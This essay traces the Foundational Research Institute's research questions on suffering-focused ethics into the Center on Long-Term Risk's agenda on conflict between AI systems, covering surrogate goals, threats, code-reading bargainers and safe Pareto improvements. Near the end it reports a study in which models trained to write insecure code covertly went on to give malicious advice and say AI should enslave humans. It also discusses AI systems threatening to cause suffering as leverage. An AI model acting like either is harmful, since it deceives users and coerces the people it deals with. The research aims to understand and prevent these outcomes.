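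In a question it rated 6/10, FRI asked whether some kind and amount of badness makes an outcome bad overall, however much good it contains. Philosophers call the view that it does "lexical", by analogy with a dictionary, which orders words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same. Ragnar Ohlsson had already argued in 1979 that if someone suffers so badly that they would rather be dead, no increase in other people's happiness can compensate.

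The difficulty is where to draw the line. If happiness can outweigh a mild headache but not torture, then somewhere between them a slight increase in pain seems to make an unlimited difference. *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2023) includes three essays on lexical views, one about the range between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering.

Any exchange rate is hard to apply to infinite amounts. FRI asked, also at 6/10, how much it would matter to avoid creating a universe in a laboratory if infinitely many universes already exist. The total suffering might be infinite either way, so ordinary addition shows no difference. On the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Infinity in Ethics* page, FRI suggested looking at other number systems, such as the surreal numbers, in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity.

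The same page has the list's only passage close to decision theory. FRI asked whether a decision's effects lie mostly in the choices of nearly identical agents elsewhere in the multiverse, or in what the decision implies about very general decision methods shared by far more agents. In the second case, FRI wanted a practical way to estimate the good and bad effects.

### What people believe

FRI also wanted to know what fraction of people hold suffering-focused views. In his 2018 essay, *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, David Althaus suggested measuring people's N-ratios and E-ratios. A person's N-ratio is how much good they think it takes to make up for a given amount of bad, and their E-ratio is how much bad they expect in the future for each unit of good.

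Someone with an N-ratio of 3 who expects one unit of suffering for every ten of happiness has an E-ratio of 0.1. Multiplying the two gives 0.3, and a product below 1 means the future looks worth having. With an N-ratio of 20, the same forecast gives 2, so the future looks worse than nothing. The two ratios make it easier to tell whether people disagree about values or about what will happen.

Althaus then worked with Lucius Caviola, Andreas Mogensen and Geoffrey Goodwin on nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first three, the team asked people in the United States to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some happy and the rest unhappy, and to say what percentage would have to be happy for that world to be better than no world.

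| Experiment | Total participants | Happiness | Suffering | Average share who must be happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 474 | Extreme, like falling in love | Extreme, like torture | 75.6% |
| 1b | 356 | Extreme | Extreme | 72.0% |
| 1b | 356 | Mild | Extreme | 82.0% |
| 1b | 356 | Mild | Mild | 64.6% |
| 1b | 356 | Extreme | Mild | 61.9% |
| 1c | 278 | Mild | Mild and exactly as intense | 61.8% |

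In experiment 1a, participants wanted about three happy people for every unhappy one. Other participants judged how much of each person's life had to be happy, and their average answer was almost the same, at 75.0%.

One explanation for this intuition is that torture is more intense than falling in love. Tomasik discusses a similar challenge to his views in Reducing Suffering's *Is my suffering focus a bias*. The worst human suffering can be much more intense than the best human pleasure, but this need not be true of artificial minds. If the difference in intensity fully explains the intuition, then the intuition gives no reason to prioritise suffering in minds with a different design.

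Experiment 1c tested this by telling participants that the two feelings were equally intense and that the people in the imagined world weighed them equally. The average answer was still 61.8%, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. That was only about three points lower than in the earlier test with mild feelings, so differences in intensity do not seem to fully explain the result. But the most common answer was 51%, which gives the two feelings almost equal weight.

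However, the percentages are poor measures of an N-ratio. On the scale in experiment 1b, extreme happiness is +100 and very mild unhappiness is −1. Someone who simply added up these scores would need only about 1% of people to be happy for happiness to outweigh unhappiness, yet participants wanted 61.9%. Many of them probably wanted a happy majority regardless of how intense the happiness and unhappiness were.

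Support for the Asymmetry was weaker still. In experiment 2a, 157 people imagined adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neutral, and rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one, about equally far from the midpoint of 4. A second experiment, with 369 people, found the same balance for an empty world and for one with ten billion people. Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which comes closest to measuring the fraction FRI wanted. About 15% of its participants thought a future child's suffering, but not its happiness, was morally relevant to a couple's decision whether to have the child.

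The difference reappeared when the populations were large. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but preferred one billion to ten billion. When the people were unhappy, participants always preferred the smaller population, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström had noticed something similar in 1978, in a passage Daniel quotes in the bibliography. Bergström thought it mattered little whether 10 or 100 completely happy generations were still to come, but a great deal whether 10 or 100 unhappy ones were.

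It would be risky to base ethics on any of these answers. In another experiment, participants compared a world of 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable with a world of the same people plus another 1,000 who suffered slightly less. They tended to prefer the second world, even though it had nearly twice as much suffering, apparently because its average suffering was lower. One of the researchers wrote in a forum discussion, *The psychology of population ethics*, that the project was mainly descriptive and that working out its moral implications would need a separate project, ideally led by philosophers.

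### Happiness as freedom from craving

FRI's 2016 case for prioritising suffering rests on four separate grounds, so readers can reject some and keep others. Besides the intuitions about new beings and torture, it includes the ideas that other values have diminishing returns and that happiness is the absence of suffering. To illustrate the last idea, it describes 1,000 Buddhist monks meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes. Nobody can save them, but pressing a button would fill the temple with a drug that causes euphoria. Pressing it seems harmless but hardly urgent, whereas turning the mild suffering of 1,000 people into agony would obviously matter a great deal.

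Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017) turned this idea into a theory of well-being in which a moment is as good as it can be for someone if and only if they have no craving to change it. A craving is a consciously felt need for the present experience to be different. Hedonists rank experiences from bad through neutral to good, but Gloor's scale runs only from perfect downwards. On this scale, deep contentment is as good as ecstasy, and Gloor thought dreamless sleep and not existing should plausibly count as equally good.

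Cravings differ from Fehige's preferences, which people have even while asleep. A worker who longs to be at the beach may forget about the beach during an enjoyable conversation with a colleague. The craving is then gone, and in Gloor's view nothing is wrong with the new moment, even though the worker never reaches the beach. Gloor also pointed to pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but are not bothered by it. If there is no reason to relieve such pain, ordinary pain may be bad because of the craving for it to stop.

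To compare this with hedonism, Gloor imagined someone lying comfortably in bed at three in the morning. If they took a short walk through the cold, they would have two hours of the most intense pleasure of their life and then forget it. Gloor thought it perfectly fine to stay in bed. A hedonist can agree that many people would stay and still say those people are missing something valuable. Gloor admitted that the two sides might agree on all the psychology and disagree only about what matters.

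Gloor also limited what tranquilism covers. Holding a newborn child seems better than quiet contentment, and he attributed much of the difference to the parent's life goals, which tranquilism leaves to other parts of ethics. On extinction, he similarly argued that an empty world might be better in terms of well-being, but that people's goals, or the need to cooperate with them, could outweigh this. These limits make tranquilism easier to accept, but they leave open how much priority suffering should have when weighed against these other considerations.

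### Which minds can suffer

Gloor's definition applies only to conscious needs, so we can't use it to tell whether a program suffers without first knowing whether the program is conscious. Many programs keep acting to change their own state, but that alone doesn't meet the definition.

FRI asked whether suffering requires introspection, as the philosopher Michael Tye has claimed. If it does, simple animals and simple programs may not suffer. At the other extreme, FRI asked whether there is suffering in fundamental physics. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of the list, FRI also asked whether people could judge abstract mathematical structures by comparing them with brains. It noted that two mathematical theories might make the same predictions while only one resembles a mind. This is a problem because whether something suffers should not depend on which theory physicists use.

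Under moral psychology, FRI asked which properties of a mind, such as emotion, agency or intelligence, lead people to care about it. The answer could matter even if nobody ever explains consciousness, because a mind could suffer greatly without the properties that attract sympathy. FRI also asked how utilitarians who focus on suffering differ psychologically from those who focus on happiness. It hoped the answer would help people understand their own beliefs.

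Tomasik thought the question of which minds can suffer was partly one of definition, and he compared consciousness to life. Biologists can describe everything a virus does and still disagree about whether to call it alive, and no further fact would settle the matter. He thought "consciousness" was likewise a word for many processes in brains, and that people have to decide how broadly to apply it. This is a form of functionalism, the view that mental states consist in what a system does, not what it is made of.

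In 2017 Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, argued that this undermined FRI's whole mission, because if nothing determines what counts as suffering, people who disagree about it have no way to settle the question. Tomasik believed that animals suffer a great deal, while Yudkowsky, whose general view of the mind was similar, was confident that they don't. If functionalists can't agree about animals, Johnson saw little hope that they would agree about AI or simulated brains. He also thought it was dangerous to combine an urgent duty to eliminate suffering with a definition of suffering that each person can choose, since together they could justify almost anything.

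Johnson's deeper objection was that the physical facts about a system don't determine which computations it performs. Under a strange enough interpretation, the movements of popcorn in a shaken bag could count as a simulation of a person being tortured. If suffering is a kind of computation and no interpretation is the correct one, there is no fact about whether the popcorn suffers.

Daniel, then FRI's executive director, replied that the concept of a table is just as vague, yet nobody finds it hard to talk about tables. Tomasik compared defining consciousness to defining justice, and said people can prefer one definition to another because it fits better with their empathy, with principles against discrimination and with cognitive science. He also thought some interpretations of a physical system are more natural and useful than others, which would presumably exclude the popcorn.

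The comparison with tables shows that vague words can be useful, but little depends on whether a flat rock is a table. With AI, the unclear cases could include most of the minds that will ever exist. Tomasik's standards also allow thoughtful people to disagree permanently, as he and Yudkowsky did about animals. Johnson agreed that some interpretations are more natural than others and wanted FRI to develop a systematic way of choosing between them.

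Johnson's own approach assumes that a mathematical object can represent each experience exactly, and that the object's symmetry corresponds to how pleasant the experience is. His group hoped to test this with brain scans. Even if the approach worked in humans, who can report how they feel, researchers would still need a reason to trust it in a machine whose reports they can't check.

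## From the list to research on conflict between AI systems

People who disagree about which machines suffer can still agree that a war between powerful AI systems would be terrible. FRI covered such conflicts mostly under "international cooperation", a heading it gave no priority score. Within a few years, these conflicts had become the group's main subject, and ethics, which had ranked second on the list, had almost disappeared from its plans.

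### Arms races and compromise

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of the list, FRI asked what pushes companies and countries into arms races, and suggested studying how tensions rose and eased during the Cold War. It also asked whether past agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons gave reason to expect cooperation on AI. Secrecy seemed a particular problem because AI weapons are much easier to build unnoticed than nuclear ones, so FRI asked what rules could govern inspections and how to watch for rogue developers without creating abusive surveillance. Other questions were more ambitious, such as how to work towards a shared world military or police force.

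Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, had already explained why rivals might prefer a deal to a race. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, including the suffering in it, and animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of building the first general AI and imposing its values. If victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, each side's expected value is 50. But the welfarists could offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects, and to keep some of every species. Each side might value that deal at 60, and would get it for certain.

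The deal works because the ecologists value the last termite less than the first elephant. An agent that values each additional unit more than the one before would rather gamble. Suppose someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If $M$ is all the available matter, a guaranteed half would be worth $M^2/4$ to them, while an even chance of getting all of it would be worth $M^2/2$. Tomasik thought such agents were rare.

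Tomasik acknowledged two drawbacks of such deals. Their terms depend on each side's chance of winning, so the powerful get more of what they want. The two sides may disagree about those chances or have reasons to bluff, which could be why animals and countries still fight. He also thought it would be easiest to divide up space before anyone left Earth. A message to the centre of the local supercluster of galaxies and back would take about 110 million years, and it would be very hard to check whether distant parties were keeping their promises.

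### Threats, distant agents and readable programs

Caspar Oesterheld worked on the more specific danger of threats while at FRI in 2016. He proposed giving an agent an extra goal that it doesn't really care about, in the hope that anyone threatening the agent would target that goal. He did not publish the proposal. Tobias Baumann later named these "surrogate goals" in a blog post, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's catalogue lists under 2018 but elsewhere dates to 2017.

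A surrogate goal could be as trivial as making sure that nobody presses a harmless button. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives a numerical example in which both sides get a payoff of 0 if there is no threat.

| Response to the threat | Threat against the true goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| The target gives in | Target −5, threatener +5 | Target −5, threatener +5 |
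| The target refuses and the threatener acts | Target −10, threatener −2 | Target 0, threatener −1.9 |

The threatener does slightly better by attacking the surrogate goal, because this takes slightly fewer resources. If the target then refuses to give in, it loses nothing it really values. For this to work, the target's AI must defend the surrogate goal as if it stood to lose 10, and the threatener must believe that it will. Otherwise the threatener has no reason to switch to the surrogate goal. The AI might also come to value the surrogate goal, protect it with another one, and give up more resources each time this happens.

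Oesterheld's 2017 paper was about cooperation without contact. Clifton explains the idea with a game from that paper, which Oesterheld based on a 1983 example by Douglas Hofstadter. In the game, Hofstadter sends the same letter to 20 people chosen for their skill at reasoning, and each must decide whether to cooperate or defect without talking to the others. Anyone who cooperates adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and anyone who defects adds $5 to their own. If all 20 cooperate, each gets $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. This is a form of prisoner's dilemma because a player gains by defecting whatever the others do. But someone who expects the others to reason in the same way can treat their own choice as evidence about theirs, and cooperate.

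Oesterheld applied this to a universe large enough to contain many similar agents with different values. If one of them acts on a compromise between all their values, that is evidence that the others will too. But the argument depends on which agents make similar decisions. According to a 2024 CLR post, people's decisions may correlate much more with those of agents who share their values, which would leave little to trade.

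In 2018 Oesterheld turned to programs that can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz had shown that two such programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This cooperation is fragile because any difference in the code ends it, even if the programs would behave identically. Oesterheld proposed a simple program that cooperates more robustly.

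### Why Clifton's agenda put conflict first

Jesse Clifton brought these ideas together in a research agenda. The Effective Altruism Foundation, which also worked on s-risks, first posted it as a series in December 2019, and the full document is from January 2020. According to *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), FRI and the foundation's s-risk work then combined under the CLR name. The group had moved to London in late 2019 and had the equivalent of about ten full-time staff.

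An AI indifferent to people has little reason to make anyone suffer on purpose, but it might do so as part of a threat. Threats work best when they target something the victim cares about, so an AI bargaining with people who want to prevent suffering could threaten to cause it. In its preface to the agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggested that such threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It cited the Cold War as an example of how dangerous threats already are and expected powerful AI to raise the stakes.

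The preface contains no estimate of how likely this is. One reader objected in the comments that an s-risk could arise without threats. If an intergalactic civilisation used 0.01% of its resources for nature simulations or realistic video games whose characters suffer, the total could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Tomasik had the same concern about simulations, which Clifton's agenda does not address. Another commenter, reviewing the agenda for the Alignment Newsletter, thought its focus made sense for people who consider s-risks far more important than extinction, but expected other technical safety work to achieve more by most other standards.

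The reviewer's colleague divided the agenda into four clusters. In the first, on strategy and governance, Clifton asked how power will be distributed when transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives. Research on international relations suggests that concentrated power isn't necessarily safer, even though a single dominant actor would have nobody to fight.

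The second cluster, on credibility and bargaining, starts from an old question: why would rational agents fight a war when it destroys things they could have shared? The political scientist James Fearon gave three explanations: they can't trust each other to keep an agreement, they have private information and reasons to bluff, or they can't divide what they are fighting over. Clifton thought the last was the least convincing. Suppose two countries want a territory worth $d$, the first would win a war with probability $p$, and each would suffer losses of $c$ from fighting. Their expected payoffs from war are $pd-c$ and $(1-p)d-c$. If they let a trusted simulation of the war decide instead, their expected payoffs are $pd$ and $(1-p)d$, so each is better off by $c$.

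Being able to inspect each other's code might make it easier for AI systems to trust each other, but it could also make their threats more believable. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and one can force the other to swerve by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. If both do it, they crash. Clifton worried that AI systems might likewise rush to commit themselves to incompatible demands, and that research on commitment could make threats more effective.

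The third cluster covers what researchers can learn from current AI methods and from people who work with AI. In a later overview, the Center on Long-Term Risk described an experiment by Julian Stastny and colleagues with LOLA, a training method in which each agent takes the other's learning into account. Agents from separate training runs cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They often failed to cooperate in a game where both want to go to a concert together but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. That game has two ways to cooperate, and each agent may have learned a different one. The result matters because competing companies will also train their AI systems separately.

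The last cluster, on decision theory, includes Oesterheld's idea of cooperating with distant agents. Clifton suggested that, because so many agents might be involved, getting an AI's decision theory right could matter even more than giving it the right goals. This is true only if such cooperation is possible, which Clifton treated as an open question.

### What Clifton kept from the list

Clifton did not present the agenda as a revision of FRI's list, so the matches below are based only on subject matter.

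| FRI's question | Outcome | Closest question in the 2020 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| What drives arms races, and what can we learn from the Cold War? | Kept | What can we learn from nuclear deterrence, ransomware and hostage-taking? |
| What rules could govern inspections? | Narrowed | How can rivals, including AI systems, check each other's commitments? |
| Which institutions would encourage cooperative AI development? | Narrowed | Which policies would make conflict between AI systems less likely? |
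| Will takeoff be hard or soft? | Narrowed | Will progress be sudden enough to leave one actor dominant? |
| What types of controlled and uncontrolled AI are there? | Narrowed | Is misaligned AI more likely to be a near miss or completely alien, and could aligned AI cooperate with it? |
| Can AI "fail safe"? | Narrowed | Can surrogate goals make threats harmless? |
| How can we work towards a world military or police force? | Dropped | None |
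| How much would an AI's workers and simulations suffer? | Dropped | None |
| Questions on ethics, wild animals, physics and anthropic reasoning | Dropped | None |

FRI had touched on decision theory only in a passage on its page about infinity, but Clifton gave it a whole section.

The research questions narrowed largely because of the intended audience. Clifton wrote for AI safety researchers and academics, and told a commenter that he had looked for questions that were especially important for s-risks but also valuable to people with other priorities. Few of these readers would have needed a defence of antifrustrationism. CLR continued to support some work outside the agenda, including on cruelty and on concern for digital minds.

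### Dividing 100 units

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later generalized surrogate goals into the idea of a safe Pareto improvement. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines this as a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

In an invented example, two AIs have to divide 100 units. Each demands either 60 or 40, and gets what it demands if there is enough for both. If both demand 60, they fight and end up with nothing. Now suppose they agree beforehand that if their demands clash, each will take 40 instead of fighting.

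| Demands | Result without the clause | Result with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 0 and 0 | 40 and 40 |
| 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |

The clause is a safe Pareto improvement because, whatever the AIs were going to demand, neither does worse with it, and both do better if they would otherwise have fought. The AIs don't have to agree on what is fair or estimate the chance of a fight.

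But the table takes the demands as given, and the clause might change them. Suppose one AI thinks there is a probability $q$ that the other will demand 40. Without the clause, demanding 60 brings it $60q$ on average, while demanding 40 brings a certain 40. It should demand 60 only if $q$ is above two thirds. With the clause, demanding 60 brings

$$60q + 40(1-q) = 40 + 20q$$

which is never less than 40. An AI that would have backed down no longer has any reason to, and its rival gets 40 instead of 60. A rival that sees this coming may reject the clause.

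DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied this kind of bargaining in a 2025 paper on program games, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's catalogue, the paper shows that under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player always prefers a program that can renegotiate. Each also prefers to accept any renegotiated result that gives them at least their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without making someone else worse off. The efficient outcomes in the example are 60–40 and 40–60, so each AI can count on 40. The paper also proves that renegotiation guarantees no more than this. If one AI could take all 100 units, the other's lowest efficient payoff would be 0, so renegotiation would guarantee it nothing.

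DiGiovanni proposes a condition called participation independence to stop the clause from encouraging higher demands. An AI must demand the same amount as it would if the other AI had rejected the clause. Suppose the first AI would normally back down to 40, but demands 60 once the second accepts the clause. The second AI's program can detect this and withhold the clause, so both get 0. The first AI would have done better not to raise its demand.

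This is a good answer if programs can verify what another program would have done in a situation that never arises. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the 2025 results depend on this, and on assumptions about when agents make commitments and how agents who reject the clause would behave. One of the paper's algorithms also needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

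Participation independence may not be enough either. An AI could demand 60 from everyone because it expects most of them to accept the clause, even though it would have demanded only 40 from a rival it knew would refuse. A stricter condition, which DiGiovanni calls foreknowledge independence, prevents this, but researchers have not settled whether it is necessary.

A 2026 post in CLR's catalogue discusses two further obstacles. An agent might reject a clause to look aggressive, or the two agents might want different clauses. In the example, the clause leaves 20 units unused, and a dispute over who gets them would bring back the original problem. Another 2026 post argues that researchers should study bargainers' beliefs instead of assuming that bargainers reach an equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best response to the other's. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld,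 2025) found that in some settings it is computationally hard even to tell whether a safe Pareto improvement exists.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to find safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier systems or their developers could rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments of this kind. Much of this is still abstract. When a commenter on the center's agenda asked for a list of scenarios in which safe Pareto improvements would help, DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios were important.

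### From conflict to malice

Safe Pareto improvements are of little use to an agent that wants to hurt its opponent. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) took up the problem of such agents soon after publishing Clifton's agenda. Its *Priority areas* (2020) included malevolent people in power alongside multi-agent systems, AI governance, decision theory and a general category for deciding what to work on. This last category still allowed for "seemingly esoteric topics like infinite ethics or extraterrestrials", both of which had been on FRI's list. In its plans for 2021, CLR made malevolence its second focus and asked how AI systems might come to want to create suffering.

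Mia Taylor's 2024 measurement agenda was about AI systems that deliberately create suffering during conflicts with one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now marks it as superseded and files it under Niels Warncke's 2026 agenda on model personas. A persona is a bundle of traits that tend to occur together. CLR wants to learn how spite, sadism and a desire to punish arise in language models and how to prevent them.

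The best-known result, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its persona research, is from Jan Betley, Warncke and colleagues. They trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or claiming that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, up to 50% of the answers were misaligned. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered too.

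This makes it more plausible that training could accidentally produce a malicious AI. It is weaker evidence about s-risks, because a model that gives cruel answers in a chat might not accept a worse outcome for itself to harm a rival in a negotiation.

### Did the list lead to the agenda?

Nobody at CLR appears to have written that the 2020 agenda grew out of FRI's list. The notice on the old page directs readers to the agenda, but this shows only that CLR considered the agenda more current.

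The links through people and papers are much stronger. Clifton wrote that several sections came from writings by Lukas Gloor, Daniel Kokotajlo, Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, and thanked Althaus, Baumann and Daniel for comments. He also cited Baumann's posts on surrogate goals and Oesterheld's work on distant agents and readable programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk confirms that Oesterheld developed some of the ideas behind safe Pareto improvements while at FRI.

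The agenda clearly grew out of research at FRI, but probably not out of the list. Tomasik's 2013 essay on compromise, written about two years before the list, already cites the Fearon article that Clifton relied on. The overlap could easily come from a shared interest in cooperation. If the list had set the direction, its top-scored questions about AI and suffering would probably lead the agenda, rather than an unscored topic.

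The research list of the Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organisation where Baumann was working by 2020, is more clearly descended from FRI's list. Its questions about antifrustrationism and about accepting a day of torture for ten happy years repeat FRI's almost word for word. The list also covers what fraction of people hold suffering-focused views, whether takeoff will be hard or soft, and how s-risks from humans compare with those from alien civilisations. For conflict between AI systems, it refers readers to CLR's agenda.
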